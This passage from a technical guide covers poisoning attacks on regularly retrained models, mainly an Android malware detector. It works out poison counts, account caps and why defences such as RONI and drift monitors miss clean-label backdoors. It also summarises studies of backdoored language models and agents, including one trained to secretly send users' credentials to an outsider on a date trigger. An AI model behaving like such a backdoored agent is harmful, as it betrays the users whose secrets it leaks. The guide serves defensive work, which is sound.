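The last two rows follow from a short formula. If the old training set has $S$ apps, each batch has $B$, and the attacker wants to reach a share $r$ of the whole training set after $k$ rounds, the poisoned share of each batch has to be

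$$r\left(1 + \frac{S}{kB}\right)$$

With $S$ = 90,000 and $B$ = 10,000, the poisoned share needed in each batch is ten times the target share for an attack in a single round, but less than twice the target share for one spread over ten rounds. A large stock of old data therefore makes a quick attack conspicuous, but is much less effective against an attacker who can poison every batch at a share closer to the target.

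The scanning service in the example supplies 5,000 apps a month. If all the poison comes through the service, it makes up 6% of the service's apps in the quick attack and about 1% in the slow one. A cap on how much any one source or uploader can contribute would therefore push the attacker towards the slow attack.

These figures are based on 0.3% being equally effective in every row, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Fine-tuning usually changes a model less than training from scratch does, so the 30 apps in the first row may be too few.

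Thirty apps may also be more than the attacker needs, because some operators train on only part of the batch they collect. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), the operator under attack picks out the most drifted samples, those least like the old training data, and adds only these to the original training set. If the operator in the example selected apps this way and fine-tuned on the 1,000 most unusual each month, an attacker would need only 3 poisoned apps, provided they were unusual enough to be selected. The operator could have people inspect the selected apps, but they would find that a clean-label poisoned app has the right label.

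### Whether to count examples or percentages

Research on language models suggests that the number of poisoned examples often matters more to an attack's success than their share of the training data. The calculations above all assume that the share decides whether an attack works.

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random places. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

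Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this effect using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on this share, the largest models should have needed about twenty times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

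The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what most operators do each month. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted a formula in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as $\log \log n$ for a dataset of $n$ examples. By this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would raise the number needed by about a quarter. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data, but adding clean data clearly offered very little protection.

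A likely explanation is that clean data contain no trigger. Suppose a crude detector counts how many training apps with a certain feature combination were benign. With 100 poisoned apps, the count is 100 out of 100, whether the rest of the training set holds ten thousand apps or ten million. Clean apps counteract the poison only if some of them contain the same combination and are labeled "malicious". This suggests that the rule should work less well for triggers made of features common in ordinary malware.

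If success depends on the number of poisoned apps rather than their share of the training data, the table overstates how much keeping old data protects the model. If 100 apps are enough, as in most of the experiments by Yang and colleagues, an attacker with ten months needs only 10 apps a month, or 0.1% of each batch, instead of 57. Yang and colleagues kept their training set at one size, so their results can't show whether the number or the share matters for malware detectors. Until someone tests this, the operator should calculate both figures and plan for the lower one.

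The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, affects how much poison an attacker needs. When Souly and colleagues lowered it to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success with a training set of 1,000 examples rose from 20 to 90. The operator controls this setting, but a low rate also makes the model learn to recognize new malware more slowly, and 90 poisoned examples is still not many.

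How the poison is spread also matters. In a separate experiment on a partly trained model, poison concentrated in a few training steps was less efficient than the same amount spread over many. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. Spreading out the uploads to avoid notice may therefore not weaken the attack, at least when the operator trains on all the collected data together.

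### Harder behaviours need more examples

Souly and colleagues obtained the well-known figure of 250 documents only for one very simple behaviour, writing gibberish. Their other experiments made models switch language or answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. None of the experiments tested whether the number stays constant above 13 billion parameters or for behaviours that involve several steps.

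Two papers from 2026 tested harder attacks. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to act as an agent that runs commands. When the system date was in 2026, the agent was supposed to do its normal work but also send the user's credentials to an outsider without mentioning it. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181.

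Pallakonda and colleagues counted a backdoor as working if its success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when poison made up nearly half the data. With about 1,000 or more, success became common. They conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, so their results are weaker support for the same rule.

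The share of poisoned examples did affect how easy the backdoor would be to find. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often attacked without the trigger. Only 7 of 27 working backdoors in this group stayed almost entirely inactive on ordinary requests, compared with 31 of 36 when at least half the examples were clean. Outsiders would rarely supply half of a large batch, but they might supply half of a small fine-tuning set for a specialised task, where too much poison would make the backdoor easier to find.

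Near the threshold, the attack's success also depended on chance. Four runs with the same data, differing only in their random starting conditions, had attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%, although their training losses (the usual measure of how well training went) were almost identical. If an operator retrains every month with new random starting conditions, poison that failed in March might work in April even if nobody adds to it.

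*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence against treating 250 documents as a universal figure. They used poisoned web text to make computer-operating agents run an attacker's command. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never carried out the attack. In four runs with 2,500, the highest success rate was 1.4%. The largest model reached a 92% success rate when 0.1% of the whole training set was poisoned, or about half a million documents.

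The 92% figure is also generous, because a request counts as a success if the agent runs the attacker's command in at least one of 32 tries. On a single try, the rate was 51%. The difference may not matter to an attacker who can reach many users.

The number of poisoned documents didn't reliably predict the success rate either. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare character string as the trigger, the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time on the smallest model, 21% on the middle one and 0.8% on the largest. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the largest model at a higher dose ranged from 4% to 20%, so chance may explain much of the spread. The models also had more clean training than those of Souly and colleagues, and it's impossible to say how much of the difference in results comes from that and how much from the harder task.

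For a language model that retrains on outside data, 50 to 250 poisoned examples is a reasonable planning estimate for a simple behaviour such as answering in the wrong language. For an agent that secretly runs commands, about 1,000 seems more realistic if the attacker can reach the fine-tuning data. The number may be far higher if the attacker can only reach web text used in the earliest stage of training.

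### Slow poisoning over many rounds

Some attacks exploit the retraining schedule by changing a model slightly in each round, until the total change is one its operator would never have accepted in a single step. The best-known examples shift what a detector treats as normal or severely reduce its accuracy. They are not backdoors, because their effect doesn't depend on a trigger in the input.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies a detector that learns the normal patterns of traffic on a large network and raises an alarm when traffic departs from them. An attacker who plans to flood the network can first add junk traffic, so that the detector learns to accept larger variations in traffic. In the "boiling frog" version, the operator retrains the detector every week and the attacker adds slightly more junk each time. The detector accepts each week's junk as normal and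 the junk enters the next training set, so the retrained detector tolerates a little more. Each week looks much like the one before, but a weekly increase of 5%, for example, compounds to a more than twelvefold increase over a year.

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived bounds on how far an attacker can shift a simple detector that uses the average of recent data as its centre and flags any point farther than $r$ from it. The attacker's best move is to add points just inside this radius, all in the same direction, so that the detector accepts them and its centre moves toward them.

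If the attacker supplies all the data and the detector remembers about $n$ points, each new point moves the centre by $r/n$. After $i$ points it has moved $i/n$ radii, and nothing stops it from going on. If the detector keeps all its data instead, each point counts for less than the last, and the total movement is at most

$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

radii, where $n$ is now the number of points it started with. For $n$ = 10,000, moving the centre by five radii takes 50,000 points with the limited memory and almost 1.5 million with the full one.

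Attackers rarely supply all the data, and this changes the result completely. If they supply a share $\nu$ and honest data keep arriving around the original centre, the honest points pull the centre back harder the farther it has moved. The two forces balance at an average distance of

$$\frac{\nu}{1 - \nu}$$

radii. With 5% of the data, an attacker can hold the centre about 0.05 radii from where it started, however many rounds the attack lasts. Moving it by a full radius takes half of all the data.

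Kloft and Laskov's kind of bound probably doesn't apply to backdoors. It depends on honest data pulling the model back, and honest apps rarely contain the trigger, so they don't counteract the backdoor in the same way. This may be why a small share of poison is almost harmless to a detector based on averages, while a fixed number of examples can plant a backdoor in a huge dataset. Operators shouldn't treat a proof of robustness against gradual shifts as protection against triggers.

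As in the boiling frog attack, comparing each round only with the previous one is a weak defense. If 57 poisoned apps arrive every month for ten months, the tenth batch looks just like the ninth, because the operator has come to expect the trigger's features among harmless apps.

A later attack kept the damage hidden until the final update. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, trained an image classifier normally and then poisoned 1,000 small updates while keeping its accuracy near 82%. These updates made the model extremely sensitive to one set of clean training images. A single update on that set then cut the model's accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. Pang and colleagues call this set a "trigger batch", but unlike a backdoor trigger, which works when someone uses the model, it does its damage during training.

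The headline result assumes an attacker with unusual powers. It comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices send changes to a shared model instead of their data, and the attacker could alter those changes directly. When the attacker could alter only the training images, the largest drop was about 12 percentage points, even with every image in the poisoned updates altered. With a tenth of the images altered, the drop was between 2 and 6 points. The attacker could also see the current state of the model throughout, which someone uploading apps to a scanning service cannot do.

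Pang and colleagues also show how misleading a poison rate can be when data arrive in a stream. Their classifier had made 40 passes through clean data before two passes through fully poisoned data. Measured over everything it had trained on, the poison rate was

$$100\% \times \frac{2}{40 + 2} \approx 4.8\%$$

while the rate in the poisoned updates was 100%. An operator who fine-tunes every month and reports poison as a share of all the data the model has ever seen would make the same attack look smaller with each passing year.

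## Recording where data come from and deciding what to admit

The slow attack on the Android detector requires 57 poisoned apps a month, none of which looks wrong by itself. An operator that stores only the apps and their labels can't tell whether those 57 came from 57 people or from one. A provenance record shows where each example came from and what happened to it afterwards. Most ways of limiting an outsider's influence on a batch require such a record.

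### What to write down for each app

The table shows a record for the torch app, with made-up values.

| Entry | Torch app | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Public scanning service | Limit the service's share of the batch |
| Account | Uploader 48213 | Count this uploader's apps |
| Time | Uploaded 3 March, collected 5 March | Hold the app back until it reaches a set age |
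| Hash | Fingerprint of the file | Notice later changes to the file |
| Labeller | Antivirus engines, no alarms on 5 March | Check the label again if the engines change their verdicts |
| Transformations | Feature list made by version 2.3 of the operator's software | Repeat the conversion and compare |
| Models trained on it | The March version and all later ones | Find the affected versions if the app proves to be poison |

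The account entry can be an anonymous code number, because the operator only needs to know whether two apps came from the same uploader. Some suppliers won't share even that, so the operator has to treat everything from each of them as coming from one account.

For a chatbot that learns from ratings, the record should also include the prompt and the version of the model that wrote the answer. Without the prompt, nobody could later find the users who kept asking the model to flip a coin and describe a "wag".

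Storage costs almost nothing, since 10,000 apps a month take up 10 megabytes even at a kilobyte per record. The last entry is easiest to keep as a separate list for each model version, and a list of 100,000 32-byte hashes takes up 3.2 megabytes. Persuading suppliers to hand over the account codes is harder than storing the records.

### Protecting the data and the record

Even a tiny edit to a file changes its hash. If the operator hashes the torch app on arrival and again just before training, matching hashes show that nobody altered the stored copy in between.

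An intruder who can alter a file may also be able to alter the hash in its record. Digital signatures make such changes detectable. The collecting software signs each record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, the intruder can't produce a valid signature for a changed record.

The intruder could still delete records, or put an old one back. An append-only log makes this visible by linking each record to the one before. If $r_i$ is the $i$-th record, $H$ the hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings, the log stores

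$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Changing or removing one record changes its hash and every hash after it. An insider with full access could recompute the whole chain, so the operator should give the latest hash to someone outside the team each month.

The US National Security Agency recommends this combination in *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide it wrote with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Under the guide's advice, whoever revises a piece of data signs the revision, and a lasting change such as cropping a picture creates a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. The software checks the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the operator stops the training and audits the whole database. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England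 and Kane, 2021) had already proposed cryptographic protection for training data as an alternative to detecting poison with machine learning.

### Intact data from a dishonest supplier

Hashes, signatures and log entries can show whether data changed after collection, but not whether the supplier was honest. The torch app was poisoned before it arrived, so its hash matches, its signature is valid and its log entry is accurate.

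The NSA and its partners make the same point about content credentials, which are signed notes attached to a picture or other file that list its origin and edits. The credentials help establish who made the file, but not whether its content is true. The guide also suggests asking dataset suppliers for a formal certificate that their data are free from known compromised data. A supplier could sign such a certificate for the torch app in good faith, because it covers only data already known to be compromised.

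A hash also protects data only from the moment someone computes it. The hashes that LAION-400M's maintainers publish expose pictures that were swapped later, but if each user computed the first hash after downloading, the swapped pictures would get valid hashes too. Freshly crawled web pages have no earlier, checked version to compare with. The guide advises organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it for now. This advice is sound but hard to follow for anyone who retrains a language model on web data.

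The operator has to assume that some suppliers are dishonest. The provenance record is still useful because it lets the operator limit how much data each supplier can contribute.

### Capping what one account can contribute

Suppose the operator accepts at most five apps per account each month. An attacker who wants to insert $p$ poisoned apps a month under a cap of $c$ needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{p}{c} \right\rceil$$

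accounts, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 57 apps and a cap of five, that is 12 accounts. The other attacks estimated earlier need anything from one account to 60.

| Attack | Poisoned apps a month | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% of the whole training set in one round | 300 | 60 |
| 0.3% of the whole training set over ten rounds | 57 | 12 |
| 0.3% of one batch, for a model fine-tuned on that batch alone | 30 | 6 |
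| 100 apps in total, spread over ten rounds | 10 | 2 |
| 0.3% of the 1,000 most unusual apps in a batch | 3 | 1 |

Needing twelve accounts hardly hinders an attacker who can open them for free, so the cap's strength depends on how hard it is to open an account. The cap protects an app store, where every account belongs to a registered developer, better than a scanning service where anyone can sign up in a minute.

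A limit on each account's lifetime total helps against slow attacks. The 12 accounts supply 570 apps over ten months, so with a lifetime limit of 20 apps the attacker would need 29 accounts. The operator could also ignore accounts younger than six months, though a patient attacker would open accounts in advance. An analyst could still notice a group of accounts that were opened in the same week and all upload five apps a month.

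At five ratings per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts to submit the 200 poisoned ratings used in the wag experiment, and 20 accounts to submit the 100 used to produce the false financial news.

Caps do not stop the attack in the inventory that takes the least effort. The five altered copies of TikTok's feature list that made two detectors block the real app fit within one account's monthly allowance. Removing near-duplicates would work better, since it would reduce the five copies to one. The NSA recommends this kind of deduplication, though mainly to stop repeated data from skewing a model. Deduplication wouldn't stop the backdoor, because the attacker can put the same trigger into a hundred quite different apps.

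### What the cap costs honest suppliers

Some accounts probably upload far more apps than others. For example, the scanning service's 5,000 apps per month might include 300 from each of ten large uploaders, such as security companies, and two from each of 1,000 small ones.

With a cap of five, the ten companies contribute 50 apps instead of 3,000, and the small uploaders lose none. The operator's monthly batch shrinks from 10,000 apps to 7,050, and the excluded apps probably include much of the newest malware, which was the reason for retraining.

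The cap also makes the attacker's job slightly easier. After ten rounds the whole training set holds 160,500 apps instead of 190,000, so 0.3% of it is about 482 apps rather than 570. The attacker now needs 49 apps a month and ten accounts instead of twelve.

The operator can ask large suppliers for the code number of each original uploader and apply the cap of five to each uploader. This is better than setting a higher limit for suppliers the operator has vetted. If a vetted company may send 300 apps, an attacker who steals its account can insert all 57 poisoned apps at once. An attacker can do the same without stealing the account if the company collects files from the public and passes them on. If a supplier refuses to provide the code numbers, the operator can take a random sample of its apps, which reduces the number of poisoned apps in proportion but doesn't lower the attacker's share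 of the apps that remain.

### Waiting before use and collecting at random times

A waiting period gives others time to correct the data. Moderators undo edits, app stores withdraw apps, and antivirus engines start to detect malware they first missed. If the operator holds each app for 30 days and then rechecks its label and store listing, an attack that depends on a temporary mistake can work only if the mistake lasts that long. This would help against malware falsely labelled "benign", which the attack by Li and colleagues may need.

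It has no such effect on the torch app, because the label is right and will still be right in a month.

The wait also leaves the detector more out of date. If the 31-point loss of accuracy in the *Moirae* tests had been steady over the four years, each month of delay would have lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points. A real detector could lose more after a sudden change in malware. A month's delay wouldn't work for a product like Cursor's Composer.

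An operator might hold back only the apps labelled "benign", the label a malware author wants, so that the rest of the training data stays recent. The newest apps in every batch would then all be labelled malicious, and the detector could learn to treat any new code library as a sign of malware.

Randomised collection addresses frontrunning, in which an attacker changes a page just before it is due to be copied. Carlini and colleagues and the NSA and its partners all advise copying pages in random order or allowing time for review before publishing a snapshot. Both measures force the attacker to keep control of the data for longer.

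If the operator of the Android detector collects from the app store at one random moment in each 30-day month, instead of at midnight on the first, an app that stays in the store for 12 hours has a 1 in 60 chance of being there at the right time. To keep 57 such apps in the store at any given moment, the attacker would have to publish 3,420 over the month. It would be easier to publish 57 harmless apps and leave them there. Random timing only helps where somebody is looking for bad data and removing it. The guide acknowledges a related limit, which is that it relies on curators to spot malicious edits, and some edits look fine to people but still affect a model.

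### Getting a second label

Scanning an app with more antivirus engines isn't an independent check against label spoofing, because several of them may detect the same planted malware file. Running the app and watching what it does would be much better, because the planted file never runs.

Analysts can't check every app, but they could check those on which the two methods disagree. If the methods disagreed on 5% of the 9,500 apps that engines label each month, analysts would have 475 apps to check, well within the 2,400 they can review. Customers' reports of false alarms should go through the same review before they change a label.

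For crawled data, the NSA suggests a consensus rule, such as trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites. As with accounts, the protection depends on how much each site costs the attacker, and expired domains are often cheap.

Relabelling can't catch clean-label poisoning. A second labeller would agree that the torch app is harmless, and the operator would then trust it more.

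### Rejecting examples that make the model worse

Caps and delays don't depend on how the data affect the model. Another approach is to train the model with and without an example and reject the example if including it makes the model worse.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) proposed a defence for spam filters called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. The paper assumed that an organisation regularly retrains its filter, for example every week, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker sends junk mail containing a whole English dictionary of 98,568 words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail. 101 such messages, about 1% of the training set, made the filter useless to most people.

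To test a new message $q$, RONI draws a small training set $T_j$ of 20 messages and a validation set $V_j$ of 50 from mail the organisation already has. It trains one filter on $T_j$ and another on $T_j$ plus $q$, counts the mistakes each makes on $V_j$, and repeats this with five different draws. The impact of the message is the average number of extra mistakes:

$$\text{impact}(q) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\left[\text{errors}(T_j \cup \{q\},\, V_j) - \text{errors}(T_j,\, V_j)\right]$$

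If the impact is too high, the message doesn't enter the training set.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. On average, every attack message reduced the number of messages the filter delivered correctly by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two numbers caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. They described the experiment as preliminary, and the gap isn't very wide, so an attacker who knows about the threshold might get below it by using a shorter dictionary.

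The method works because the training set is small. One message among 21 can change a filter noticeably, while one among 100,000 would hardly change it. The small set also keeps the amount of computation manageable, although the Android operator would still have to train about 50,000 small models a month, five for each of 10,000 apps. But a detector trained on 20 apps may be too crude to be a useful guide to one trained on 100,000.

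RONI failed against a second attack in the same study. The attacker wants to block one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing words likely to appear in it. When the attacker guessed half the words correctly and added 100 of these messages to a mailbox of 5,000, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. RONI couldn't distinguish the attack messages from ordinary spam, because the damage showed up only on an email that hadn't arrived yet.

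That failure suggests an easy way to improve the defense against targeted attacks that the operator can foresee. If the trusted reference set, a small, hand-checked dataset closed to outsiders, includes TikTok and other popular apps, the operator can see when new training data cause the model to block them. To catch a backdoor this way, the operator would have to guess the trigger.

### Testing a whole source at once

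A single poisoned example may do too little damage to notice, but all the examples from one supplier may together do noticeable damage. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues grouped examples by provenance. Their example is a network of sensors, where an attacker can probably take over some devices but not all. The operator groups the data by device, trains one model on all of it and another without one device's data, and compares the two on a trusted set. If the model trained without that device's data does better, the operator removes the data and moves on to the next device.

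Grouping also lets the operator test each device's data without having any trusted data. The operator splits each device's data at random into a training half and an evaluation half. When testing a device, the operator leaves its data out of both halves, because poisoned data in the evaluation half would distort the measured accuracy. Baracaldo and colleagues demonstrated this in a simple simulation with 200 honest data points and 30 poisoned ones. When they removed the poison from the training half only, measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, so the poisoned source looked useful. When they removed it from both halves, accuracy rose to 93%.

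They tested the version with a trusted set more thoroughly. In one experiment, two of 12 devices supplied 200 poisoned points out of 1,000, which cut accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The method needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and with 280 it did almost as well as a model trained only on clean data. An improved version of RONI did poorly against the same attack.

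The method did not always help. When each device supplied 50 points and a tenth of the devices were compromised, accuracy was 83.4% with the method and 85.8% with no defence. The likely reason is that the method wrongly rejected a large group, which Baracaldo and colleagues warn can do a lot of harm. The experiments were also easier than real use would be, since compromised devices sent only poison and the others sent none.

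For the Android detector, the amount of extra training depends on how the operator groups the apps. Testing each of the four sources that supply apps takes only four extra trainings a month, but rejecting the scanning service would discard half the batch. Testing the service's 1,010 uploaders individually would be more precise but would take 1,010 trainings, each on nearly 100,000 apps.

### Why a backdoor passes both tests

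Both methods look for data that make a model worse at its ordinary work, and neither study tested a backdoor. They would probably find little sign of the poison in the attack by Yang and colleagues, because removing all of it would have changed the detector's F1 score by somewhere between a gain of 0.003 and a loss of 0.002. Where removal lowered the score, the test would have counted the poison as helpful.

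The rule that Baracaldo and colleagues used rejects a group if leaving it out improves the score at all. It would sometimes reject the attacker's apps by chance, but it would also reject many honest groups by chance, because most small groups barely affect the score. To avoid this, the operator has to ignore small improvements, but any margin wide enough to keep the honest groups would very likely admit the backdoor too.

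RONI has the same problem with single apps, because the model learns about as much from the torch app as from any other harmless app, and the validation set contains no malware with the trigger.

Even an operator who knew the trigger could miss the attack if they tested one account at a time. If 12 accounts supply 57 poisoned apps and the operator leaves out one account, at least 52 poisoned apps remain, which is probably enough to keep most of the backdoor's effect. The models trained with and without that account would look almost equally bad, so the operator would clear all 12. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and left cooperating sources for later work. A cap on uploads is useful, but it pushes the attacker to spread the poisoned apps across cooperating accounts.

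Baracaldo (2018) seems to have recognized the limits of the approach, since a later summary of the group's work recommends activation clustering for backdoors instead. This method groups training examples by the activity they cause inside the model and doesn't rely on a drop in accuracy.

These tests are still worth running against attacks that damage accuracy, but an operator should not treat a pass as evidence that a batch contains no backdoor.

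### What the law requires and what agencies advise

Very little of this is compulsory. The table sets out the main official texts.

| Text | Status | Who it is for | What it asks of a retrained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Measures against data poisoning, where appropriate, and control of feedback loops |
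| *AI Data Security*, May 2025 | Advice | Organisations that use AI, especially in US government, defence and critical infrastructure | Provenance records, signatures and checks whenever new data come in |
| ETSI EN 304 223, December 2025 | Voluntary standard | Developers and operators of AI systems in use | Secure maintenance, including updates and monitoring |
| UK code of practice, January 2025 | Voluntary code | Developers and operators | Regular threat reviews that cover data poisoning |

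Article 15 is the only one of the four that creates a legal duty by itself. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of high-risk systems must take measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data and on pre-trained components. This duty would cover both the poisoned batch and the downloaded starting model.

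A separate paragraph of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers systems that continue to learn after release. It requires providers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. This rule concerns a system learning from its own errors rather than deliberate poisoning of its retraining data. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act treats accidental faults as a matter of robustness and deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. The duty to defend against an attacker therefore comes from the cybersecurity paragraph, whether or not the system keeps learning.

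The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, or if it poses a significant risk in listed areas such as employment and law enforcement. A malware detector for ordinary phones probably belongs to neither group. Large general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, as defined in the Act, have separate cybersecurity rules in Article 55.

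The EU's amendment of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, also postponed this duty. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to those connected with regulated products.

Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An operator could argue that a monthly retraining with the same features and architecture leaves the design unchanged. If regulators accepted that, a model could stay outside Article 15 for years while new data replaced all of its original training data. The amended provision doesn't mention retraining, so whether it can count as a significant design change remains open.

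Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle", but Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent" performance. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. The Act also has a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force, which lists the risks of systems that keep learning as one reason for monitoring after release, according to the version in the AI Act Explorer. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans.

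*AI Data Security* is far more specific, but it is only advice. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says that defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure "are encouraged" to review it. Its most useful recommendation for a retrained model is to verify and validate again whenever new data or user feedback enters, and to protect that data as well as the original training data. The guide also advises cleaning the data before every training or fine-tuning run.

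Two parts of the guide are weaker. It recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poison when there are few poisoned examples. Experiments that Souly and colleagues published a few months later suggest that this offers very little protection. The guide also treats gradual change as a likely sign of natural drift and abrupt change as a likely sign of attack. An operator who relied on this would be poorly prepared for the boiling frog attack or for an attack that uses 57 apps a month.

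*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard from the standards body ETSI, with 13 principles that run from design to disposal. Several apply to the work described here, including those on tracking assets, securing the supply chain and documenting data. Two more cover security updates and monitoring the system's behaviour during maintenance. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it.

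Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a consulting firm's summary of the standard, states that organisations should treat major updates as significant changes to the system and reassess its security. It would be sensible to treat a change of data source or training method as a major update, but it is less clear whether a routine monthly retraining counts as one. An operator who decides that it doesn't would skip the reassessment just when poisoned data can enter the model.

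Following the ETSI standard doesn't by itself prove compliance with Article 15. Nolte and colleagues explain that providers get a presumption of compliance only from standards the Commission has accepted for that purpose, and that the Commission asked two other bodies to draft them. A customer can still make the ETSI standard binding by writing it into a contract.

The standard grew partly out of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is also voluntary. The code says that developers and operators "shall" analyse threats and manage security risks, and that their reviews should cover data poisoning, but it binds only those who choose to follow it. It also asks them to investigate outside providers before working with them, which would be a good reason to press the supplier of the paid malware feed for its sources. According to a January 2026 notice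 on Wired-Gov, a site that carries government announcements, the UK planned to bring the code into line with the ETSI standard soon.

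## Monitoring data drift, and telling drift from poison

Once a batch has passed the admission checks, the operator can compare it with earlier data before training on it. Many operators already use drift monitors to make this comparison, so that they know when a model is going stale. Poison also changes the data, but most monitors miss small amounts of it, and those sensitive enough to catch it also raise alarms over harmless changes.

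Part of the reason is that most drift detectors take no account of an adversary, as *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) notes. The paper describes adversarial drift as a change that affects only malicious samples, depends on the model in use and makes that model perform worse. That description fits malware rewritten to evade a detector. Clean-label poisoning is nearly the opposite, because the torch app is harmless and the malware detector's accuracy stays the same.

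### Watching the error rate

The simplest monitors track how often the model is wrong. In the Drift Detection Method, which Gama and colleagues proposed in 2004, the operator calculates the error rate $p_i$ after $i$ labelled examples, together with its standard deviation

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1 - p_i)}{i}}$$

The monitor stores the values from the model's best period, $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$, and raises an alarm when

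$$p_i + s_i \geq p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$$

Suppose the Android detector at its best gets 5% of 10,000 apps wrong. On another sample of that size, the alarm would go off at an error rate of about 5.4%, or about 43 extra mistakes. Thirty poisoned apps wouldn't set it off even if the detector got every one of them wrong. The detector probably gets nearly all of them right, because they are harmless apps labeled "benign".

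Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, make the same objection to error-rate tests. *Online AutoML* (2026) provides some evidence from poisoned data streams in networks of connected devices, using EDDM, a related test that measures the gap between one error and the next. Very few of the alarms coincided with poison, and when the attack flipped labels, there was no clear overlap. Flipped labels create errors directly, so a clean-label backdoor would probably be even harder to find this way.

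Error rates also require correct labels, which may arrive late. The Android operator gets labels from antivirus engines immediately, but the engines miss some new malware at first, so an early error rate mostly measures agreement with the engines. In fraud detection, the bank may have to wait weeks for a customer to report a false charge. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated waits of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 transactions. Monitors that used no labels detected drift every time the inputs changed. They missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged, which no monitor can detect without labels.

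### Thirty poisoned apps among ten thousand

A poisoned batch does change the inputs, at least slightly, so a test that compares inputs has something to find. The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one feature at a time. For every value $x$, it takes the share of apps in each batch whose feature is at most $x$, written $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$, and finds the largest gap:

$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|$$

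At the usual 5% significance level, the test reports a difference between batches of $n_1$ and $n_2$ apps if

$$D > 1.36\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2}{n_1 n_2}}$$

For two batches of 10,000 apps, the threshold is 0.019.

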